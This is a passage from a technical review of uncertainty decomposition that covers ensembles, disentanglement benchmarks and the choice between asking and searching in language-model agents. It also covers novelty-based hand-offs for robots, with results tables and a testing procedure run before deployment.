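In a 2026 reply, Paplhám and colleagues argue that two accurate scores should be correlated if the true quantities are. The true quantities are correlated when a classifier makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous inputs. On the repeated labels of CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the true irreducible and reducible losses was 0.87. Across eight other image datasets with repeated labels, on subjects such as plankton and tree species, it reached 0.62.

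The CIFAR-10 correlations of 0.93 and above look much less alarming next to the figure of 0.87, although the two studies used different networks. That figure doesn't settle the question for ImageNet, where Mucsányi and colleagues estimated an unavoidable correlation of at most 0.45. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which leaves out errors that all the predictions share, whereas Paplhám and colleagues count those errors as reducible loss. The expected correlation therefore depends partly on the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

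Wizgall and colleagues calculate excess correlation by subtracting the true correlation from the estimated one. For an ordinary neural ensemble on their regression tasks, the estimated scores had a correlation of 0.36. This was 0.10 above the true value if epistemic uncertainty means excess loss, and 0.07 below it if it means the spread of plausible functions. Under the second definition, they found the problem less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. Some methods still failed badly. For example, the two scores from NGBoost-NIG, a tree-based method, had a correlation of 1.00, at least 0.58 too high under any of their definitions. Methods with little excess correlation weren't necessarily the most accurate.

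De Jong and colleagues avoid relying on the correlation between scores by changing one source of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment they varied the training set from 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic score. In the other they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change mainly the ambiguity score. They used the resulting loss of accuracy to measure how much uncertainty each change had added. Their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error is the average of four numbers:

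- how far each score's correlation with its own source falls short of 1 (two numbers)
- how far each score's correlation with the other source differs from 0 (two numbers)

They also prove that checking each score against its own source isn't enough, because total uncertainty can pass both checks. If a system used total uncertainty for both scores and it tracked both sources perfectly, the four numbers would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, for an average error of 0.5, and any pair of scores should have a lower average error.

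An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet had an error of 0.25. Its epistemic score, mutual information, was well separated from ambiguity, as its correlation with label noise was only 0.015. But its ambiguity score, mean entropy, was not separated from the model's lack of knowledge, and its correlation with the effect of training-set size was 0.947 in magnitude.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained from scratch had an error of 0.33, while one whose members were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained ImageNet weights had an error of 0.55, slightly worse than using a perfect total score for both scores. Mucsányi and colleagues also started from pretrained weights on ImageNet, which may explain some of the high correlations they found. An engineer who builds an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained network should check especially carefully for confusion between the two scores.

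The ambiguity score doesn't always err in the same direction. De Jong and colleagues found that it rose as the CIFAR-10 training set grew, while Mucsányi and colleagues found that it usually fell. In the latter's five-network ensemble, mean entropy dropped from 0.235 nats with a tenth of the data to 0.084 with all of it. Training time may explain the difference, because De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on the smaller sets, which gives networks more chance to memorise the examples and become overconfident.

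These experiments measure averages over whole datasets. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good average doesn't guarantee correct scores for the individual inputs a deployed system acts on. They warn against using separated scores in high-stakes settings without first testing them thoroughly in the specific application.

### The best score depends on the task

Paplhám and colleagues also tested whether a method that does well at one use of epistemic uncertainty does well at others. They ranked 14 methods on three tasks:

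- **Detection:** separate novel images from familiar ones.
- **Labelling:** choose the label queries that most improve the retrained model.
- **Regret:** withhold the inputs with the highest epistemic scores, so that the average reducible loss on the rest is as low as possible.

The table gives the rank correlation between the methods' rankings on two tasks. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. APPA-REAL is a set of face images with several guesses of each person's age. Where a cell has two values, the first is for novel images that resemble the familiar ones and the second is for novel images that are very different.

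| Comparison | CIFAR-10H | Eight image datasets (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret and labelling | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Detection and labelling | 0.34 / 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.21 / 0.31 |
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The bottom row shows that the regret rankings were fairly stable from one training run to the next, so chance doesn't explain the disagreement. The medians exclude the three datasets, out of eight, where chance might have explained it.

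Even a perfect measure of reducible loss was a poor guide to which images to label. On seven of the eight image datasets (the other was too small for this test), querying the images with the highest true reducible loss was about as good as random selection or slightly worse, and standard scores such as entropy generally did better. On APPA-REAL, it beat random selection but still generally did worse than the standard scores. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, by contrast, selecting generated ImageNet photographs by true reducible loss took far fewer queries than selecting them by entropy. The difference may depend on whether the images with the largest errors resemble many others, since labelling unusual images does little for the rest of the dataset.

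The methods ranked similarly on the regret task and on selective prediction, which aims to keep total error on accepted inputs low. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10H, but total error and reducible loss put most of its images in nearly the same order, so these data can't show whether separate scores help. On the two datasets where the orderings clearly differed, combining a method's two scores brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible result than using its better score alone, so current estimates captured little of the potential benefit.

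A builder should test a novelty score on the action it will trigger. If the score controls hand-offs, the builder should measure how much reducible loss the hand-offs remove. If it selects label queries, the builder has to retrain the model and measure the improvement. AUROC on a novelty-detection benchmark measures neither of these, and it matters most for a system that must keep out inputs of an unknown kind.

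### A test before deployment

The following procedure tests whether ambiguous inputs are scored as novel, whether novel inputs are scored as ambiguous, and whether the second score is worth having. The first two steps take most of the effort.

1. **Collect repeated labels.** Take a few hundred random inputs from real use and get several independent labels for each. An input on which readers split evenly has about a 6% chance of getting five identical labels, but only a 0.2% chance of getting ten. Such labels can also improve the score itself. Mukherjee and colleagues found that their ambiguity score tracked human disagreement only on datasets whose labels recorded it.

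2. **Build a test set with clear, ambiguous and novel inputs.** *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes Dirty-MNIST with Fashion-MNIST as the main community standard for this purpose. A real application needs its own equivalent, with several kinds of novel input. At least one kind should lie close to the training data, like the matched wines, and the engineer should not have used any of them to tune the score. Twenty novel inputs are too few. With a true detection rate of 90%, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points.

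3. **Check each score against both targets.** The table gives four comparisons. Repeated labels show which familiar inputs are ambiguous and make it possible to estimate reducible loss.

| Score | Comparison | Desired AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Ambiguous inputs against clear ones | Near 100% |
| Novelty | Novel inputs against all familiar ones | Near 100% |
| Novelty | Ambiguous inputs against clear ones, with similar reducible loss | Near 50% |
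| Ambiguity | High reducible loss against low, with similar annotator disagreement | Near 50% |

The two-class example would pass the first comparison and fail the third if its centres were at −4 and 4, because the density at the midpoint would be so low. Matching the inputs in the third and fourth comparisons allows for real correlation between the two kinds of doubt. The ambiguity score doesn't need to be low on novel inputs, as long as the novelty test flags them first.

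4. **Retrain with noisy labels, if computing time allows.** *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaces between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random and measures both scores on a clean test set. Its ratio is 0 if the epistemic score is perfectly separated from the noise and 1 if the two scores are fully entangled. It treats values above 0.3 as a sign of substantial contamination. This test is less useful for feature density, since wrong labels also change the Gaussian that the engineer fits to each class.

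5. **Compare the whole system with one that uses total uncertainty.** Calibrate the classifier first, give both systems the same actions and the same number of hand-offs, and add up the cost of their decisions. In the routing experiments, calibration accounted for most of the gain on real data. Peale and colleagues expect separation to help when reducible and irreducible loss are not too closely correlated. If the simpler system costs no more to run and makes decisions that are just as good, there is little reason to keep the second score.

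6. **Choose a fallback in advance.** If the novelty score flags too many ambiguous inputs, the system can put one cut-off on total uncertainty and send everything above it to the same place. The reviewer should then be able to answer "cannot tell" or ask for a better image. Where no reviewer is available, the system can abstain and either ask for clarification or, as Peale and colleagues also suggest, flag the input for later inspection. A score that misses novel inputs is a harder problem, because a confident mistake can have low total uncertainty too. In that case the designer may have to restrict the system to sources that closely resemble its training data.

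The checks need to continue after deployment, because the inputs may change. Reviewers can record whether each case was clear, ambiguous or novel. Their records would quickly show a rise in ambiguous hand-offs from 4 to 40 per batch. Finding novel inputs that the system missed requires a separate audit of accepted cases. In the invented batch, feature collapse leaves 10 novel inputs among the 941 accepted, so a random check of 100 would find about one, and a check of 500 about five.

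## Applying the distinction to language models and robots

An image classifier has to work with the image it receives, but a language model can often improve its input by asking the user a question or searching for a document. Engineers call such a system an agent if it can also act, for example by sending an email or cancelling a booking.

Suppose a user tells a travel agent of this kind, "Cancel my flight to Rome." The agent might be unsure for several reasons.

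| Reason for doubt | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several readings | The user has two flights to Rome | Ask the user which one |
| The model lacks a fact | The ticket may not be refundable | Look up the fare rules |
| The task is beyond the model | The airline disputes a complicated refund claim | Hand off to a human or a stronger model |
| Several answers are equally good | The user also wants a film for the journey | Pick one |

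The ambiguity in the first row can be resolved by asking the user one question, so it doesn't fit the textbook definition of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. But more training data still wouldn't help, because no training set could show which flight this user means.

### Does the split survive a conversation?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts doesn't work for agents that talk to users. If the conversation so far is treated as fixed, even a perfect model can't tell which flight the user wants to cancel, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the agent can ask, which makes the same uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user turns out not to know either, it becomes irreducible again. Kirchhof and colleagues follow the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in 2009 that the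 labels only express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

They also point out that researchers disagree about the terms even when no conversation is involved. Suppose a model has learned that the probability of an event is either 0 or 1, but not which. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the two remaining explanations, but close to its minimum if it means the number of explanations left. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many examples were nearby.

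Instead of separating ambiguity from novelty, they propose studying underspecification, where the user hasn't made the task clear or has left out information needed to do it. The agent would ask follow-up questions to reduce it. Asking these questions resembles active learning, except that the answers only have to help with the current request.

In the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction because an agent can use it to decide what to do next. The agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, but if it lacks a fact, it should use retrieval (searching for information and adding it to the model's input) or hand off the task. Searching can't reveal what the user meant, and asking users for facts they may not know wastes their time.

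In their survey, Lin and colleagues also concede part of the objection. An unreliable online service adds noise that the agent can sometimes reduce by repeating the query, so this uncertainty doesn't clearly belong to either category. They therefore add three sources of uncertainty to the usual two: tools and the environment, errors that build up over many steps, and claims passed on by other agents.

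The two positions overlap. Kirchhof and colleagues also want agents to ask about unclear requests and look up missing facts, and they accept that the traditional split is useful for choosing training data. They recommend starting with the possible actions and using whichever scores help to choose between them, and they cite the density and entropy tests of Mukhoti and colleagues as an example. A designer can follow this advice without deciding what to call each kind of uncertainty, provided that the system can identify which response will work.

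### Asking the user or searching for documents

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, tested whether language models could make this choice. Their benchmark, ConfuseBench, has 650 cases from five datasets covering question answering, assistance and the use of software tools. Each case has one of three problems, and the model has to choose the matching remedy:

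- Relevant documents are missing, so the model should search for more (250 cases).
- The request is ambiguous, so it should ask the user (250 cases).
- The model has what it needs but still fails, so it should reason step by step (150 cases). Liu and colleagues note that a larger model might also help here, which would be a hand-off.

The models mostly attributed problems to ambiguity in the user's request. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous cases but only 19% of those with missing documents and 20% of those beyond its ability. For Llama-3-70B the figures were 97%, 12% and 2%. In one example, the user asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the only document supplied is about London. A model might ask whether the user meant London, when it should search again.

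Liu and colleagues improved the choice by having the model write a follow-up question first. If the follow-up just repeats the request, the model probably hasn't understood it and should reason further. Otherwise, the model judges twice whether a search or the user could answer the follow-up. If the two results differ, the model is given a made-up answer to the follow-up and prompted for a different one. For "Which city do you mean?", a model given "New York" can easily offer "London", which suggests that only the user can answer. If the follow-up is a factual question the model can't answer, it tends to repeat the made-up answer, which suggests that a search is needed.

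The table shows how often four of the six models chose the right remedy.

| Model | Chosen directly | Judged from the follow-up question | With the made-up-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 56.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 40.8% | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.4% | 52.9% | 54.8% |

On the full benchmark, always asking the user would be right 38% of the time, and Llama-3-70B's direct choices were barely better. Most of the improvement came from writing the follow-up question. The made-up-answer test added less, and it can fail when a question has many correct answers. For example, a model could easily give a different correct answer to "Which airlines fly to Rome?", but the agent should look the airlines up rather than ask the user.

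All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may choose better. GPT-4o simulated the user, and real users may be less patient or not know the answer. The results still give a reason to check where an agent sends its questions, since an agent that often asks for clarification can be failing to search when it should.

Asking about every ambiguity would also be tiresome. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, were ambiguous. One remedy, which Lin and colleagues attribute to Deng and colleagues, is to choose the question with the greatest expected information gain and ask it only if that gain outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. If the user is equally likely to mean any of four bookings, two to Rome and two to Oslo, all on different dates, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Asking for the city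 removes 1 bit, and asking for the date removes both.

### When a question has several right answers

Many uncertainty scores for language models measure how consistent a model's answers are. Semantic entropy, for example, samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy across the groups. A high value usually suggests that the model lacks the information needed to answer.

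In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain why this works for questions with one right answer. For these questions, the reducible loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If the entropy over two possible answers is at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.8, so the reducible loss is at least 0.22 nats. High entropy therefore guarantees some reducible loss. Low entropy usually means little reducible loss if the model is accurate on average, though the model can still be confidently wrong.

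The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues give the example of asking for one essential component of the fire triangle, where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They estimated the true answer distribution from how often facts occurred together in text, which gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. A model with exactly these probabilities has an entropy of 1.1 nats and no reducible loss. If oxygen were the only right answer, the same probabilities would give a reducible loss of 1.24 nats. Because the model's answer probabilities are identical in both cases, no calculation on them alone can distinguish the two.

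An ensemble doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If two models are each certain of a different answer and the true split is 50/50, they disagree as much as possible, but their average prediction is exactly right. Tomov and colleagues tested existing scores on two sets of questions with several answers and found them close to random at estimating reducible loss.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 scores on 539 matched sets of three questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second has several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that the model should ask what the user means. The table gives average results for five models. A value of 0 means that rejecting the answers with the highest uncertainty works no better than rejecting at random, and 1 means that the score gives every bad answer a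 higher uncertainty than every good one.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density (agreement in meaning, combined with answer probabilities) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
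| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

Uncertainty scores are too high when a question has several right answers. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and gives each of ten equally good answers a probability of 0.1, every answer has an uncertainty of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A system that hands off uncertain answers would send a person questions that the model had answered correctly.

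Ambiguous questions make the scores too low. The models usually chose one reading and answered it consistently, so these answers looked more certain than their ordinary mistakes. They requested clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five never did. However, their instructions didn't mention this option, so these figures describe their default behaviour rather than the best they could do.

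When questions had several right answers, a few scores improved slightly instead of declining on two of the smaller models, perhaps because those models had learned only one valid answer and kept repeating it. In a smaller test, the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same general decline, but the performance of GPT-5.4's stated confidence fell only modestly, from 0.625 to 0.542, when all three kinds of question were mixed.

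A separate ambiguity score could correct some of these errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that a model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes better when combined with information about ambiguity. The method needs training questions labelled for ambiguity, which many applications don't have.

### Using clarifications to separate the causes

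The usual ensemble method is hard to apply to a deployed language model. Lin and colleagues note that there is normally only one model, so there is no disagreement between models to measure, and the standard formula counts all the model's uncertainty as aleatoric. To get around this, Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024 to vary the question instead of the model.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, build on this idea. Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could refer to a team or a player. The method has three steps:

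1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question.
2. The model under test answers each version several times.
3. Differences between the answers to different versions count as ambiguity, and differences among answers to the same version count as epistemic uncertainty.

This reverses the usual interpretation of disagreement in an ensemble. If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" for the team and "Yogi Berra" for the player, the ambiguity is 0.69 nats and the epistemic uncertainty is zero, both measured with ordinary entropy. The agent should ask whether the user meant the team or the player. If the model instead gave two teams equally often for the team version of the question and two players equally often for the player version, the epistemic uncertainty would also be 0.69 nats. The agent would then need to look up the answer even after the user had replied.

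Walha and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with a version that accounts for partial similarity in meaning, so "very hot" and "fairly hot" count as closer than "hot" and "cold". They found that this version detected ambiguous questions better than earlier methods.

The method still has difficulty with questions that have several right answers. "Name one component of the fire triangle" is already clear, so the clarified versions would probably all produce the same mix of heat, fuel and oxygen. The method would count that mix as missing knowledge and trigger a needless search. The method also takes many calls to the model, since generating ten answers for each of five versions means 50 answers in total. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) calls for a more efficient method for medical questions, where response time is limited.

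### Two early designs for robots that ask for help

Robots face the same choice, but their mistakes can be harder to undo. Two earlier designs put the request for help at different points.

Hoque and colleagues introduced ThriftyDAgger in 2021 for robots that learn by imitating a person. The robot hands control to the person when its situation looks novel or when it estimates that it is unlikely to complete the task. The person's actions then become part of the training data.

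Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo in 2023 for robots that plan with a language model. According to Lin and colleagues, the robot uses conformal prediction to find the set of plausible plans and asks for help when the set is too large for it to act alone.

If someone asks a robot to put "the cup" in the dishwasher and two familiar cups are on the table, KnowNo would probably keep both as plausible and ask which one. ThriftyDAgger's novelty test would find nothing unusual, and its risk test would help only if the robot had learned that such instructions often lead to failure. If the table instead holds one object of a kind the robot has never seen, and the planner confidently misidentifies it, KnowNo may be left with a single plausible plan and go ahead, whereas a novelty test might stop the robot.

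A large set of plans can also result from the robot's ignorance rather than an unclear instruction. The cause matters little if the person who gave the instruction is present and can also show the robot what to do. It matters more when different people can help with each problem, such as a customer who knows which cup they meant and a technician who knows how to handle the new object.

### Testing hand-offs with vision-language-action policies

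A vision-language-action policy is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tested novelty scores for one such policy, SmolVLA, on ten simulated household tasks.

They criticise a common way of testing uncertainty scores, in which the system abstains on the most uncertain inputs and the evaluator measures the errors on the rest. Suppose a policy attempts 100 situations. It succeeds in all 60 clear ones and fails in half of the 20 ambiguous ones and half of the 20 unfamiliar ones, so its overall failure rate is 20%. If it abstains on all the ambiguous situations, the failure rate on the remaining 80 is 12.5%. The rate is the same if it abstains on all the unfamiliar ones instead. A score meant to measure epistemic uncertainty can therefore do well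 on this test by detecting ambiguity.

A hand-off test can distinguish the two scores if it counts the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the policy fails 10 times in ambiguous situations and 10 times in unfamiliar ones. The supervisor always succeeds in the unfamiliar situations but, like the policy, fails in half of the ambiguous ones. Handing over the ambiguous situations leaves the total at 20 failures, while handing over the unfamiliar ones reduces it to 10. If the evaluator assumes that the supervisor is always right, both choices appear to leave 10 failures, and the test can't distinguish the scores.

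Keller and colleagues therefore measured the actual gain from handing over to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human. Their novelty score compares an observation's internal features with those of the training demonstrations. With one demonstration at distance d, the score is approximately 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly it rises with distance. It is 0 at the demonstration, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. Additional demonstrations nearby lower the score.

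They tested two versions, which used features from different parts of the policy, and compared them with disagreement between two separately trained policies. In the table, 0 is the gain from random hand-offs and 1 is the gain from the best choice in hindsight. "Within tasks" means that the score was used to choose between different starts of the same task.

| Score | All tasks | Within tasks | Within tasks, with altered inputs |
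|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, from the part that generates movements | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Novelty, from the part that reads images and text | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Spread of one policy's actions | 0.29 | 0.06 | Not tested |
| Number of demonstrations for the task | 0.52 | 0 | Not tested |

The novelty scores did as well as disagreement between policies without needing a second policy, and one of them scored 500 starts in 0.8 minutes instead of 38.8. The spread of a single policy's actions did much worse. It can be high simply because there are several good ways to pick up a cup, just as having several right answers raises a language model's uncertainty.

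Counting the demonstrations for each task (bottom row) did as well as any score in the first column, so that test mainly rewarded knowing which tasks the policy had practised. The scores were much more useful within tasks when Keller and colleagues altered the inputs, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out a camera. This test was favourable because the supervisor had trained on the same kinds of alteration. With the robot's wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded half the time and the original policy never did. However, when something partly hid the target object, handing over lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points.

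Keller and colleagues also computed separate novelty scores for each camera, the instruction and the robot's position. A reworded instruction raised only the instruction score, and a shifted main camera raised only that camera's score. These scores could help a robot choose between asking the user to rephrase and checking its camera, though the study didn't test such responses. When an instruction named objects that weren't in the scene, none of the separate scores detected the problem better than chance, because each input was familiar on its own. Scores for the whole policy detected the unfamiliar combination almost perfectly. In that case the robot should probably ask the user, even though a novelty score revealed the problem.

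### Asking before the irreversible step

The agent with two flights to Rome should ask before it cancels anything. Suppose it has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong flight, and that a wrong cancellation counts as a loss of 1 and a question as a loss of 0.05. Asking first reduces the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.05. If the agent asks only after it cancels a non-refundable ticket, the answer can't restore the ticket, so the question raises the expected loss to 0.55.

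An agent that asks for help whenever its risk of failure exceeds a cut-off treats these two moments alike. Lin and colleagues instead recommend estimating the advantage of intervening, which is how much better the outcome would be if the agent got help now than if it continued. Including the penalty for asking, this advantage is 0.45 before the cancellation and −0.05 after it.

Sometimes the agent should search the bookings before asking, because it might discover that one of the flights has already left. Waiting is useful while the next steps require little work and can be undone, so a good time to ask is often after the searches and just before the cancellation.

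Confidence at each step doesn't show how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds about 60% of the time. If they always occur together, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no two ever occur together, it succeeds 50% of the time. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence in a single step falls below 90% would not ask in any of these cases.

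Late steps in a task also need separate tests. Lin and colleagues recorded the stated confidence of four language models on tasks with up to 50 steps. It didn't consistently predict success better than a simple estimate based on the step number. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task, when there may be little time left to recover.

In the robot study, Keller and colleagues measured the benefit only for hand-offs made before a task began, with the supervisor starting from the same position as the policy. In a separate test, they altered the inputs partway through a task and found that the scores usually rose over the next 50 steps. That test doesn't show whether the scores would rise before the robot dropped something, or whether a person could take over in time.

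A timely warning is also useless if the system doesn't act on it. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Yeke and colleagues in which robots went ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do. One safeguard is to restrict irreversible actions in advance, whatever the uncertainty score. The travel agent could search bookings freely but would need the user's confirmation before every cancellation. This would lead to some unnecessary questions, but the user would always see them while the ticket was still valid.
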